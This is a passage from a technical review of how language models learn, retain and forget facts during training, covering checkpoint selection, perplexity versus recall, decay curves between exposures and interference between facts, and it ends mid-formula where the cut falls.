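Mousavi and colleagues also gave the original models the articles in their prompts, as a measure of how well training could have done. The search system chose from all the documents or from the 100 main pages, and in a final condition the model simply got the correct document. They compared these with the best checkpoint from any strategy. The numbers of entities at or above 60% were:

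| | Before training | Best checkpoint | Search, all documents | Search, main pages | Correct document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 17 | 33 | 25 | 36 | 42 |
| LLaMA 8B | 36 | 43 | 51 | 65 | 73 |
| LLaMA 1B | 12 | 23 | 39 | 48 | 52 |

Retrieval beat the best checkpoints by a wide margin for the LLaMA models, but the results for OLMo were mixed, although the paper says that retrieval "consistently outperforms" them. For OLMo, searching all the documents gave slightly higher recall on the less common entities and the same recall on the common ones, but eight fewer entities reached the threshold. The comparison favors training, because the best checkpoint was chosen from about fifty per model for its score on the same probes used in the comparison.

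Even with the correct document, OLMo passed on only 42 entities, fewer than the much smaller LLaMA 1B. The document contains the answers, so the failures must come from how the model reads the text, how it words its answers or how ROUGE scores them. The same problems presumably lower the scores of the trained models, so 42 is a more realistic ceiling for OLMo than 100. The best trained version reached 33.

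### How perplexity can improve while recall falls

As the example of the 1,000-token article showed, the few tokens that carry facts barely affect the average loss, so OLMo's perplexity could fall even while the model forgot facts. Its fall from 8.28 to 7.65 reduces the total loss of a full 2,048-token segment by about 162 nats, while making each of 30 answer tokens ten times less likely would add only about 69.

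This shows that the loss can hide forgetting, but training also raises the probability of those 30 tokens each time it reaches the article. A bigger problem is that predicting a word inside its article is a different task from answering a question. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the Wikipedia article on the film *Oppenheimer* as an example. The sentence "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" appears halfway through and doesn't name the film. By then the model has read several sentences about *Oppenheimer*, and it can learn to produce Lame's name from that particular text. The text is missing when the model is asked only "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?"

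Jiang and colleagues trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights on the opening sections of 256 articles about films until its perplexity reached 1, meaning that it predicted practically every token with certainty. After this training, it answered only 27.6% of questions about the films correctly, up from 9.5% before. The answers make up a small share of the articles' tokens, but that can't explain the low score, because at a perplexity of 1 the model predicts those tokens correctly too. With the article in its prompt, the model answered 72.2% of the questions correctly without being trained on the articles.

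A fact's position in an article also affects how well a model can recall it. Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the answer?*, found that models trained on documents could answer questions about the first sentence but struggled with facts from the middle or the end. They attribute this to training the model to predict each token from all the text before it. A fact in the first sentence has little text before it, so the model learns it in conditions closer to those of a question.

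This explains why low perplexity doesn't guarantee high recall, but not why recall should fall. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as perplexity approached 1. Their set-up differed from the 100-epoch run in several ways that could matter. They mixed 64 question-answer pairs into the documents, because without them the model had trouble keeping to the question-and-answer format after several epochs. They also compared separate runs of different lengths, each with its own schedule for reducing the learning rate. Their results therefore don't track a single model from one epoch to the next, and the models could have learned and forgotten individual facts within each run.

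### Rising loss with improving recall

Loss can also be misleading in the opposite direction. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) wanted a coding assistant to remember what its user had told it without keeping the conversation in the prompt. They generated long conversations about ten software projects and used another model to extract facts, such as which database a project uses. For each fact, they generated 20 short question-and-answer exchanges. They then trained a LoRA adapter for each project on about 18,000 of these exchanges, using Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights.

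They trained the model for twelve epochs and tested it after each one with 1,146 questions across the ten projects. The average loss on the correct answers was lowest at epoch 3 and then roughly doubled, which is normally taken as a sign that a model is memorising its training text and getting worse at everything else. But the share of questions the model got wrong kept falling until epoch 8, when it reached 19.6%, and stayed near that level afterwards, so stopping at the lowest loss would have ended training five epochs too early.

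A minority of very badly predicted tokens caused the rise in average loss. After the first epoch, the worst-predicted tenth of tokens had losses of 4.8 or more. By the end, this threshold had risen to 11.9, a probability of about 1 in 150,000. If a tenth of the tokens have that loss, they add about 1.2 to the average, however well the model predicts the others. Many of these tokens may not be factual errors. Suppose the reference answer is "Redis, 100 requests per minute per IP", but the model now puts nearly all its probability on an answer that starts "We limit each IP to 100 requests". It then gives "Redis" a tiny probability as the first word. The grading model was told to be lenient about wording, so it would accept either version.

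*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a related effect in multiple-choice tests. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct option, while accuracy depends on whether that option is more probable than the others. An answer can therefore become less probable while its margin over the other options grows. In a one-billion-parameter model trained for 64 epochs on the same text, the gap between right and wrong options kept widening after the loss on held-out text had begun to rise.

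Dennis and colleagues recommend tracking the median token loss instead of the mean. Over the twelve epochs, the median had a correlation of 0.994 with the share of wrong answers, compared with −0.506 for the mean. The 0.994 is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two curves that drop steeply and then flatten out will correlate strongly. The median is also insensitive to rare tokens, including those that carry facts. By epoch 12 it was nearly zero, but the model still got about a fifth of the questions wrong.

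They report only the overall error rate for each epoch. The rate was about level between epochs 8 and 12, like LLaMA 1B's recall, and could hide a similar amount of learning and forgetting.

### Choosing a checkpoint

People training a model usually save several checkpoints and keep one. If they want the one that recalls the most facts, they should choose it by testing each checkpoint with questions, not by perplexity. In the runs that Mousavi and colleagues report, perplexity was always lowest at epoch 10. Choosing by perplexity would have lowered OLMo's recall by ten points under plain LoRA, compared with epoch 2, and by seven points under the step-wise penalty. The difference was small for the LLaMA models. The best LLaMA 1B checkpoint averaged between 41% and 42%, against 40% at epoch 10, and the best LLaMA 8B checkpoint was about one point ahead of the last one in the same run. The paper's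 warning that choosing by perplexity "systematically favors" models whose knowledge has decayed is therefore based mainly on the OLMo results.

Other kinds of fine-tuning give similar results. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), which trained models to carry out tasks as agents, found that held-out loss was lowest after about one epoch, but the success rate kept improving for several more. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 points. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) analyzed 75 training runs, mostly in mathematics, and found that the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss scored 0.76 points worse than the last one.

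They also found that testing checkpoints on held-out questions may not be worth the trouble. In 60 of the mathematics runs, choosing the checkpoint that answered the most held-out questions correctly beat choosing by loss by 0.71 points. It beat keeping the last checkpoint by only 0.01 points, with a margin of error of about a third of a point either way. There was little to gain in these runs, because the best and worst checkpoints were typically only 3.5 points apart. By contrast, OLMo's recall varied by ten points among the listed epochs alone, and the last checkpoint was the worst.

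It is risky to stop training as soon as recall drops, because it may recover. By the calculation used above, LLaMA 8B under plain LoRA went from 38 known entities to 29 in epoch 4, then back to 37 in epoch 5. With the step-wise penalty, its count fell in epoch 2, long before it peaked. It's safer to finish the run, keep every checkpoint and compare them afterwards. For this reason, *Don't stop me now* (2026) treats when to stop training and which checkpoint to use as separate decisions. It found that the best way to choose a checkpoint was usually, but not always, to rank them by the measure one cares about.

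The questions used to choose a checkpoint shouldn't also be used to report its result, because luck on those questions partly determines which checkpoint wins. Dennis and colleagues chose eight epochs using their test questions, and even their "held-out" loss came from those questions. This probably did little harm, as the error rate was nearly flat from epoch 8 onwards. Mousavi and colleagues picked the best of many more checkpoints, with larger differences between them. They had enough probes to choose a checkpoint with half and report results on the other half. The number of questions needed for choosing depends on the task, but Chang and colleagues gained 0.87 points on commonsense questions by using 1,024 of them to choose instead of 32.

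If a model knows different facts at different points in training, even the best checkpoint will lack some that an earlier one had. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* addresses this by taking answers from eight checkpoints and choosing the most common one. On competition mathematics, this scored at least seven points higher than taking the same number of answers from the last checkpoint. With LoRA, keeping eight checkpoints only requires storing eight small adapters. The method might help less with facts, since the correct answer would not be the most common one if the model knew the fact at only one of the eight checkpoints.

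### Do the cycles show overwriting?

Mousavi and colleagues infer from the repeated cycles that newly learned knowledge "is continually overwritten". This follows only if the entities that reached 60% did so because the model stored new facts, the later drops were real losses, and updates made for other text caused those losses.

It is doubtful that reaching 60% meant storing new facts. OLMo's recall was 41% before training, so many entities needed only one or two more right answers to count as known. Only one of the five probe types asks about an entity's current situation, and most of the others ask about things an older version of the page could have contained. OLMo also gained ten entities in the first epoch, when it was readapting to producing encyclopedia text, which might have made old facts easier to recall. The paper doesn't separately score the probes whose answers changed.

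OLMo learned hardly anything under the original-model penalty, so that run helps show whether the drops were real losses. The model still acquired two to five entities and forgot two to four at each of the five listed checks. That makes 31 changes of state, against 33 under plain LoRA, so turnover in OLMo is not evidence that new facts were stored and overwritten. The runs differed in the balance of changes, with 9 gains and 24 losses under plain LoRA and 17 gains and 14 losses with the penalty. In the LLaMA models, by contrast, plain LoRA produced clearly more changes than the penalised run, with 61 against 38 for LLaMA 8B and 44 against 12 for LLaMA 1B. Some of this extra turnover may be real learning and forgetting, and some may be near-tied answers flipping more often because the weights moved further.

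Answers can also go from right to wrong when they don't depend on a single fact. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* tracked a model through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, always taking its most probable answer. On one set of olympiad problems, the model's answers to 32.3% of the problems went from right to wrong at some point, even as its overall score improved. Solving such a problem takes many steps, and a small change in any of them can make the answer wrong.

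Repeated runs would show how much of the pattern is chance, but Mousavi and colleagues report no repeats or random seeds for the training. The five runs they mention repeat only their analysis of the model's internal circuits. The other OLMo runs are a partial substitute, since four of the five strategies show an early peak followed by a decline, though they share the same model, articles and probes. Heineman and colleagues use the variation between checkpoints as a stand-in for the variation between runs. That variation was small under the original-model penalty, where OLMo's count stayed between 18 and 20. Plain LoRA moves the weights more and is probably noisier, but a fall from 27 to 13 is still hard to put down to chance, so OLMo did get worse at answering these questions.

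It is less clear whether that was because other text overwrote the facts, and the choice of weights to train may have contributed. Earlier research suggests that models store facts largely in their feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately. Those layers stayed frozen here. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters on the attention layers alone learned worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, even with the same number of trained weights, but it measured loss on instruction and reasoning data, not recall of facts. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) tested adapters as stores for documents and also found that attention-only adapters were the weakest.

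The adapter may also have been too small for so much text. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters on invented phone numbers and altered facts, from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens at a time. At any rank, accuracy dropped as they added more facts, and it dropped sooner at lower ranks. The Wikipedia articles must run to millions of tokens, but most of those tokens are easier to predict than a phone number, so the two datasets can't be compared directly. If the adapter did fill up, new material would overwrite old, but that would result from the adapter's small size and wouldn't show the general limit on learning from documents that the paper claims.

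Training only the attention layers can't be the whole explanation, because Dennis and colleagues also trained only those layers, at a lower rank, and raised accuracy from 11.8% to 80.4%. They trained all four attention matrices instead of two, but the training text probably mattered more. Each of their facts appeared in about 40 to 60 differently worded exchanges per epoch, in the same format as the test. A fact on a Wikipedia page might appear once per epoch, in a sentence that doesn't name its subject. Back and colleagues compared the two kinds of text using the introductions of research papers. LLaMA 8B scored 3.2 out of 10 after training on the original text and 5.9 after training on 40 question-answer pairs made from it.

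Overwriting means that particular later updates removed a fact. With only one test per epoch, the results can't show which updates removed it, or whether it faded gradually or disappeared at once.

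## How a fact gains and loses strength between exposures

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested a model after every update to follow facts between exposures. (This is a different Chang from the one in the checkpoint study.) They found that the probability the model assigns to a fact jumps each time it trains on that fact, then falls, quickly at first and more slowly later. Whether the model ends up knowing the fact depends on how much of each jump remains at the next exposure.

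### A jump at every exposure

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed OLMo's original training from saved checkpoints, with the same data in the same order, and added the passages to the training batches. Forty passages appeared ten times word for word, 100 updates apart. Another forty appeared on the same schedule but with new wording each time, and the last forty appeared once. OLMo then trained on ordinary text for another 1,500 updates.

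Each passage had 15 probes, which were sentences with the final phrase missing. Five copied sentences from the passage, five reworded those sentences, and five required combining several parts of the passage. The score was the log-probability the model assigned to the missing phrase, which can show changes far too small to alter the model's answer.

A jump takes several updates to reach its full height, because the optimizer carries part of each gradient over into later updates. Chang and colleagues therefore look for the highest log-probability in the 50 updates after an exposure and call that moment the local acquisition maximum. Let ℓ(t) be the log-probability at update t, tᵢ the moment just before the i-th exposure, and mᵢ the maximum that follows it. Effectivity is the height of the jump:

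E(i) = ℓ(mᵢ) − ℓ(tᵢ)

Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains t updates after the last maximum, m_N:

R(t) = [ℓ(m_N + t) − ℓ(t₁)] / [ℓ(m_N) − ℓ(t₁)]

Suppose a phrase has a log-probability of −6.0 before the first exposure. It rises to −5.0 by the tenth exposure and peaks at −4.7 twenty updates later. The tenth exposure's effectivity is 0.3, the rise from −5.0 to −4.7, and the total gain since before the first exposure is 1.3. If the log-probability falls to −5.35 over the next 1,000 updates, 0.65 of that gain remains, so the retainability is 0.65 / 1.3, or 50%. The phrase's probability goes from 0.25% to 0.9% and back to 0.5%, so the model would almost certainly have answered wrongly at all three points.

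In the real runs, the first exposure produced the largest gain, and later exposures produced gains of about the same size as each other. Copied sentences gained the most, and the probes that combined several sentences gained the least.

### How fast the gain fades

When Chang and colleagues plotted R against the logarithm of t, the points fell close to a straight line. Each tenfold increase in the time since the last maximum costs the model the same share of its gain, which they call the decay constant, a:

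R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

For the 7-billion-weight OLMo about a fifth of the way through its training, a was 0.25 on copied sentences from the passages it saw word for word. Together with their estimate of where the line reaches zero, that gives roughly:

| Updates since the last maximum | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gain remaining | 85% | 60% | 35% | 10% | 0% |

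The last two columns are extrapolated because the measurements stop after about 1,500 updates. Chang and colleagues call the relationship a power law, but a power law would be a straight line only if R were also on a logarithmic scale, and it would never reach zero. Their line reaches zero, and their explanation of why models don't learn rare facts depends on it doing so.

They report that the gain fades faster when the model sees the same text repeatedly than when it sees paraphrases, and suggest this as a reason why removing duplicates from training data helps. Their appendix makes this look less secure. These are the decay constants for the reworded probes:

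| | Same wording | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, early checkpoint | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| OLMo 7B, middle checkpoint | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| OLMo 7B, late checkpoint | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| OLMo 1B, middle checkpoint | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 1B, late checkpoint | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| OLMo 7B, middle checkpoint, small batches | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Paraphrases have a clear advantage only in the first row or two. The two conditions also used different passages, which may explain some of the difference. And because R is a share of the gain, faster fading doesn't mean that less is left. Repeating the same text produced larger jumps, and 1,000 updates after the last exposure, the improvement was about the same with both methods. Paraphrasing did nearly close the gap between copied and reworded probes, which matters if the aim is to answer questions. *FictionalQA* (2025) found that models may not learn a fact fastest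 from its shortest, plainest statement, and *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes the role of repetition as still debated.

The 7B model gained more per exposure than the 1B model, even at the same learning rate, but their decay constants were similar. More pre-training didn't increase the gain per exposure. The gain faded more slowly at the late checkpoint, but OLMo's learning rate had dropped by more than half by then, and the difference disappeared when Chang and colleagues trained all three checkpoints at the same constant rate. A lower learning rate therefore seems to slow forgetting.

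Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, reached a different conclusion about the effect of the stage of training. They trained OLMo checkpoints of different ages on biomedical abstracts, inserting Chang and colleagues' passages ten times during the run, and the later checkpoints had learned less about the passages by the end. Both results can be right, because Chang and colleagues measured the jump just after an exposure and Kim and colleagues measured what was left when the run finished. Later checkpoints also forgot more, but Kim and colleagues measured this on six general benchmarks, not on the invented passages.

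Batch size appears to have had the largest effect. With batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, the gain on the same probes would reach zero after about 2.8 billion tokens instead of 105 billion. Most of that 37-fold difference arises because each small batch contains one sixteenth as many tokens. The number of updates before the gain reaches zero falls from about 25,000 to 11,000. Chang and colleagues also reset the optimizer for the small-batch runs, which made the first updates unstable. Tokens are still the right unit for training on a fixed collection, because the number of tokens between two exposures to a page equals the size of the collection, whatever the batch size.

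### Facts the model sees too rarely

If the gain in a fact's log-probability fades completely before the model sees the fact again, the next exposure has no earlier gain to add to. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval that still leaves some of the gain the learnability threshold. Popular facts recur well within this interval, so their log-probability rises until the model gives them as answers. Obscure facts recur too rarely for their gains to accumulate, however long training continues. This would explain why language models know so little about obscure subjects.

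Adding up the effects of repeated exposures suggests a less sharp boundary. Suppose each exposure adds the same amount, g, to the log-probability, and each addition fades separately along the line in the first table. Just before each new exposure, a fact that recurs every 100 updates would be about 27g above its starting point, compared with 2.4g for one that recurs every 1,000 updates and 0.12g for one that recurs every 10,000. The model would hardly learn the last fact, even though its interval is well below the threshold of 25,000. Longer training wouldn't raise these levels, because additions more than 25,000 updates old no longer count. If additions instead faded along a power law that fell slowly enough, they would never quite disappear and the total would keep growing. Measuring R for 25,000 updates could show which curve is right.

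Chang and colleagues did not check when a rising probability turns into a correct answer, but Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) come closer to doing so in *Train Once, Answer All*. They trained a new OLMo-2 model with 1.5 billion weights from scratch. Every 1,000 updates, a control program measured the probability the model assigned to facts about invented entities, then adjusted how often those facts appeared in the upcoming training data. At the end of training, the measured probability was 0.05, short of the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of questions about the entities correctly. Bordt and Pawelczyk also tracked individual batches of ordinary text. As Chang and colleagues had found, likelihood spiked just after the model trained on a batch, then lost much of that gain.

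Gottesman and colleagues tested a one-billion-weight model at intervals during pre-training and found that how often a fact appeared didn't alone determine whether the model learned or forgot it. The model acquired the most facts in the last interval, when the learning rate was lowest. Slower fading at low learning rates could have contributed to that.

### What consolidation would require

A fact is consolidated if the model can still recall it through later training without being taught it again. To learn a fact, the model must gain more from the exposures than it loses between them. But if each gain fades along the same curve regardless of how many came before it, the model starts to forget the fact as soon as the exposures stop. For the fact to be consolidated, the fading must slow with repetition, or stop while the right answer is still the model's most likely one.

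Chang and colleagues give decay constants for passages that appeared ten times but not for those that appeared once, so their runs don't show whether the extra nine exposures slowed the fading. Bordt and Pawelczyk's control program could be used to test whether facts consolidate. If they do, the program should need fewer and fewer exposures to hold a fact at a constant probability.

Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence in *Retentive or Forgetful?*. They sorted facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 23 groups by type, such as birthplaces or official languages. Each group had 10,000 facts, and each fact had five wordings. They taught BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, one group at a time and then repeated the whole cycle, testing every group after each step. They used both pre-trained and untrained versions of each model.

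The untrained models lost a group almost as soon as training on the next one began, and later cycles didn't help. Their few remaining correct answers depended on whether the latest group shared answers with the earlier one. The pre-trained models also forgot a great deal in the first cycles, but with each repetition their lowest score within a cycle rose and their scores varied less, until they retained all 23 groups throughout the cycle. A BERT model trained from scratch began to show this pattern after 80,000 of its 1.5 million pre-training updates.

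So the losses between exposures shrank with repetition, as consolidation requires. But the other 22 groups were also being repeated. Once a model predicts a group well, training on it produces small errors and therefore small updates, which do little damage to anything else. The facts may have survived because the updates had become smaller, rather than because the facts had become harder to erase. Teaching the model a 24th group after the last cycle would distinguish between the two explanations, because unfamiliar facts would produce large updates again.

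Surviving training on facts that really are new is a stricter test. O'Neill ran a version of it, teaching one invented fact and then ten more, and found that the first fact's survival depended mainly on whether the later ones were taught with varied examples or one repeated sentence. O'Neill did not vary how often the first fact had been refreshed over a long period, which a test of consolidation would need.

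Another test is whether a forgotten fact is quicker to learn the second time, a method that goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus's experiments on his own memory in 1885. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, applied this method to single facts in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. One copy of the model learned, for example, that Myrorak's element is zoridium. A control copy saw "Myrorak" and "zoridium" just as often but never together, and a third copy learned a wrong element for Myrorak. All the copies then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 other facts. After 100 updates on this stream, Zhou retrained each fact separately and measured how fast it returned.

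The model relearned facts faster than the control copy learned them, by an average of 0.18 nats of log-odds over the first 16 updates. A new fact needed just under four updates to reach a probability of 90%, and earlier teaching saved about 0.7 of an update, or 18%. Earlier teaching of a wrong answer saved nothing, so the benefit came from learning the particular pairing of question and answer, not from practice with that kind of question. However, the model had only partly forgotten the taught facts, which were still about 0.4 nats ahead when relearning began. The saving was still positive after Zhou's adjustments for this head start, but those adjustments rely partly on extrapolation.

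The saving in relearning stayed about the same size from 50 to 250 updates into the stream, while recall fell and partly recovered. This suggests that some trace of the fact outlasts the loss of recall, although a trace that speeds up relearning is weaker than a fact the model can still recall. The trace may not last indefinitely. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks relearned most suppressed rules of an artificial language faster than new networks learned them, but this advantage had largely gone after longer fine-tuning.

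Spaced repetition gives a more indirect test, because lengthening the gaps between reviews can only work if the material fades more slowly after each one. *When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) applies a flashcard schedule to continual pre-training on Wikipedia. A text comes back after one update, then after six, then after gaps that keep multiplying, and it restarts the schedule if its perplexity is too high. With a fifth of each batch given to old text, TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) scored 49.0% on questions about the old articles under this schedule, against 25.2% when the old text was chosen at random. Always choosing the text with the highest perplexity gave only 27.4%, so timing seems to matter as well as difficulty. The old articles mostly contain facts from pre-training, though. The score without any review was also only 11.7%, lower than guessing among the usual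 four options would give, so some of the loss was probably in how the model answered. A record of how long the gaps grew for each article would be more direct evidence of slower fading.

### Facts that contradict common knowledge

Some facts seem to last without any such schedule. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM-8B, a Google model with 8 billion weights, on ordinary instructions paired with answers, two examples at a time. Occasionally they replaced one of the two examples with a short false passage, such as a description of clouds as sheep that graze in the sky. Each passage had four to six odd keywords, and they tested whether the model still predicted those words where they appeared in the passage.

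After 200 differently worded presentations of the false passage, the model could still predict many of its keywords 10,000 updates later. Even ten presentations were enough for it to retain some of them. A mundane passage with the same keywords, about sheep and garden gnomes on a farm, faded much sooner, and so did a version of the false passage with its words jumbled. Sun and colleagues conclude that models best retain text whose novelty falls between the ordinary and the random.

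The evidence for that is thin, since it comes from five false passages. A simpler explanation than novelty is that ordinary text contains plenty about farms and nothing about sheep in the sky, so further training keeps teaching the model other ways to continue the mundane passage but not the strange one. Sun and colleagues found that the weight changes from the false passages were almost unrelated in direction to those from the instruction data, with a cosine similarity of 0.003 (identical directions would give 1). This would explain the difference only if the mundane passages overlapped more with the instruction data.

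Sun and colleagues describe forgetting that is fast at first and then plateaus, which sounds like consolidation, while Chang and colleagues describe a steady decline. Both may be describing the same curve. If a model loses 25 points of its gain over the first 1,000 updates after update 111 and another 25 over the next 10,000, the decline is steady on a logarithmic scale of updates, but the second stretch looks almost flat on an ordinary scale. Counting correct keywords makes it look even flatter, because a keyword's probability can fall a long way before another word becomes more likely.

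### Recovery without further teaching

Both kinds of decay curve only go down, but recall can also come back before the model sees the fact again. Cao and colleagues noticed that a group of facts sometimes collapsed after one step and returned after the next, although neither step had taught it. Most collapses followed training on a group with very few possible answers, such as continents. When they mixed several types of fact into each step, the collapses became rarer and shallower. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, recall of old facts also collapses and then returns during training on new facts alone, before declining more slowly. Zhou's taught facts also regained some of their lead without review. A single low score after an update may therefore reflect a temporary disturbance and be a poor measure of how much of the fact is left.

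The order of the documents can produce a more regular kind of recovery. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, trained Pythia-1B, an open model with one billion weights, on 100 news articles in a fixed order, ten updates for each article, and went through the whole sequence five times. In the second pass, the loss on the first article rose as expected while the model trained on the others. It peaked around the sixtieth article and then began to fall, and by the time the first article came round again the model had made up more than half of what it had forgotten. Yang and colleagues measure this with a recovery score:

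recovery = (highest loss − loss just before the next exposure) / (highest loss − loss just after the previous exposure)

If the loss on an article is 1.0 just after training, rises to 3.0 and has fallen to 2.0 by the time the article returns, the recovery is 50%. Recovery was stronger in larger models and disappeared when Yang and colleagues shuffled the articles on every pass. The model never saw two articles together, so it could not have learned from the text which one came next. Yang and colleagues think that neighbouring articles in the sequence develop similar representations, so training on one also helps with the other. This is supported by their finding that training on an article helped with the one before it nearly as much as with the one after.

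Most fine-tuning shuffles its data, so this probably doesn't explain the cycles that Mousavi and colleagues saw from epoch to epoch. But it does affect testing, because when documents repeat in a fixed order, a test just before a document returns measures the model after it has recovered and misses the low point in the middle of the epoch.

### From pre-training to a small collection

Chang and colleagues' curves come from a setting quite unlike fine-tuning on a few thousand documents. Each passage filled part of one sequence in a batch of 2,048, whereas Mousavi and colleagues trained on two segments at a time, so each document dominated its own update. The small-batch runs suggest that this should make the jumps higher and the fading faster. Mousavi and colleagues' exposures were also much further apart, at one per epoch of thousands of updates instead of one every 100 updates. If the line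 from the small-batch runs applied, about a tenth of the gain would remain after 5,000 updates, which fits with facts that come and go from one epoch to the next. This figure is only a rough guide, because those runs still used 64 times as many sequences per update and trained all the weights. Sun and colleagues used batches of two, and a single exposure every 1,200 updates was enough for perfect prediction of the keywords, at least for facts as strange as theirs.

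Pre-training also differs in using new text at nearly every update, so stored facts keep weakening. In a small collection every document repeats, and if Cao and colleagues' results carry over, the model should forget less between exposures as it learns to fit them all. Contrary to that expectation, OLMo declined over ten epochs, perhaps because its adapter was small.

Finally, Chang and colleagues used facts about invented subjects, so the model had no earlier answer. An updated Wikipedia page often replaces a fact the model already knows. In that case the model starts out giving the old answer a much higher probability, and the gains from exposures to the new fact have to close that gap before its answer changes.

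## Why learning one fact disturbs others

The probability a model assigns to a fact falls between exposures to it, even though most of the text it trains on in between is unrelated. The usual explanation is interference, in which an update for one fact changes the model's output on another because both facts use the same weights. A simple mathematical model of memory gives the size of this effect for any pair of facts. The size depends largely on how similarly the network represents the two subjects.

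### Recall as an associative memory

An associative memory stores pairs of keys and values, and returns a value when given its key. For the question "Which country is Milan in?", the key represents the subject and the relation (Milan, country), and the value is the answer, Italy. Unlike a database, which stores each pair separately, an associative memory adds all the pairs together in one matrix, so a key similar to Milan's also retrieves some of "Italy".

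Each unit in a feed-forward layer has an input vector, which determines what it responds to, and an output vector, which it adds to the model's representation of the text when it responds. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats the input vectors as keys and the output vectors as values, and identifies the training texts that activate each key most strongly. One key responds to text ending in the word "substitutes". Another, in a deeper layer, responds to text ending in a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

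Recalling a fact about a person also uses attention layers. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises the steps that earlier research identified. An early attention layer combines the parts of the name at its last token. The feed-forward layers use the combined name as a key to look up what they store about the person, and add it. A late attention layer then selects the attribute needed to complete the sentence, such as the person's university. Some information about the relation therefore enters after the lookup, but treating subject and relation as one key keeps the arithmetic simple.

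Experiments that freeze part of a model support this division of labour. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* describes teaching 8,000 unfamiliar facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The model learned 94% of the facts when only the feed-forward layers could change, and 1% when only the attention layers could. This adds to the doubt about whether Mousavi and colleagues' attention-only adapters stored many new facts, although Dennis and colleagues did teach facts with such adapters.

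### One update and two facts

Let the memory be a matrix with one row for each possible answer. Multiplying a row by a key gives that answer's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Now take one step of gradient descent, with learning rate η, on fact b, whose key is k_b and whose correct answer is c. The gradient of the loss with respect to an answer's score is that answer's probability, minus 1 if the answer is correct. The step therefore changes the row of answer y by:

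Δ(row y) = η · (1[y = c] − p_y) · k_b

Here p_y is the probability the model gave to y on fact b, and 1[y = c] is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Multiplying this change by the key of another fact, a, gives the effect on that fact:

Δ(score of y on a) = η · (1[y = c] − p_y) · (k_b · k_a)

The last factor is the overlap of the two keys, which for keys of length 1 is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. Fact a enters the formula only through its key, so the update is the same whether or not it helps the model answer a correctly.

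Suppose the model knows that Milan is in Italy and then learns that Bergadena, an invented town whose name combines Bergamo and Pasadena, is in Greece. Before the update, it gives Bergadena a probability of 0.6 of being in Italy and 0.1 of being in Greece. With η = 1, which makes one step do the work of many small ones, Greece's score on Bergadena rises by 0.9 and Italy's falls by 0.6. If the two towns' keys overlap by 0.7, Milan gets 70% of each change:

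| | Score of Italy | Score of Greece | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan before the update | 3.00 | 2.00 | +1.00 |
| Change | −0.42 | +0.63 | −1.05 |
| Milan after the update | 2.58 | 2.63 | −0.05 |

The model now places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, the margin would have fallen only to 0.85.

A real network has many layers, and training changes the keys as well as the rows. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives a formula that covers this case. If g_a and g_b are the gradients of the two facts' log-probabilities, one step on b changes the log-probability of a by:

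Δ log p(a) = η · (g_a · g_b) + η² · R

The product of the gradients replaces the key overlap and the prediction errors. R depends on how the gradient of a changes along the step, and matters little if the step is small enough. Adam, a common optimizer, also rescales each weight's gradient before applying it, which can increase or reduce the overlap between two facts.

### A thousand new facts

One update usually has a far smaller effect than in the Milan example, but fine-tuning makes thousands of updates. If the new facts have varied answers and keys, some raise Milan's margin and others lower it. Suppose each of 1,000 facts moves the margin by 0.03, up or down at random. Most of these effects cancel, and the typical total change is 0.03 × √1,000, or about 0.95. If every fact moved the margin in the same direction, the total would be 30.

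That is enough to erase a small margin. A fact with a margin of 0.5 would have about a 30% chance of being lost, and one with a margin of 2 about a 2% chance. After 10,000 such facts, the typical total is 3, and the chance of losing the fact with a margin of 2 rises to 25%. Random effects can also help a fact whose correct answer is 0.5 behind, giving it the same 30% chance of coming out ahead without further training on that fact.

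*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations* derives a similar rule for a memory with many possible answers:

chance of forgetting ≈ g( m / (η · √(S / d)) )

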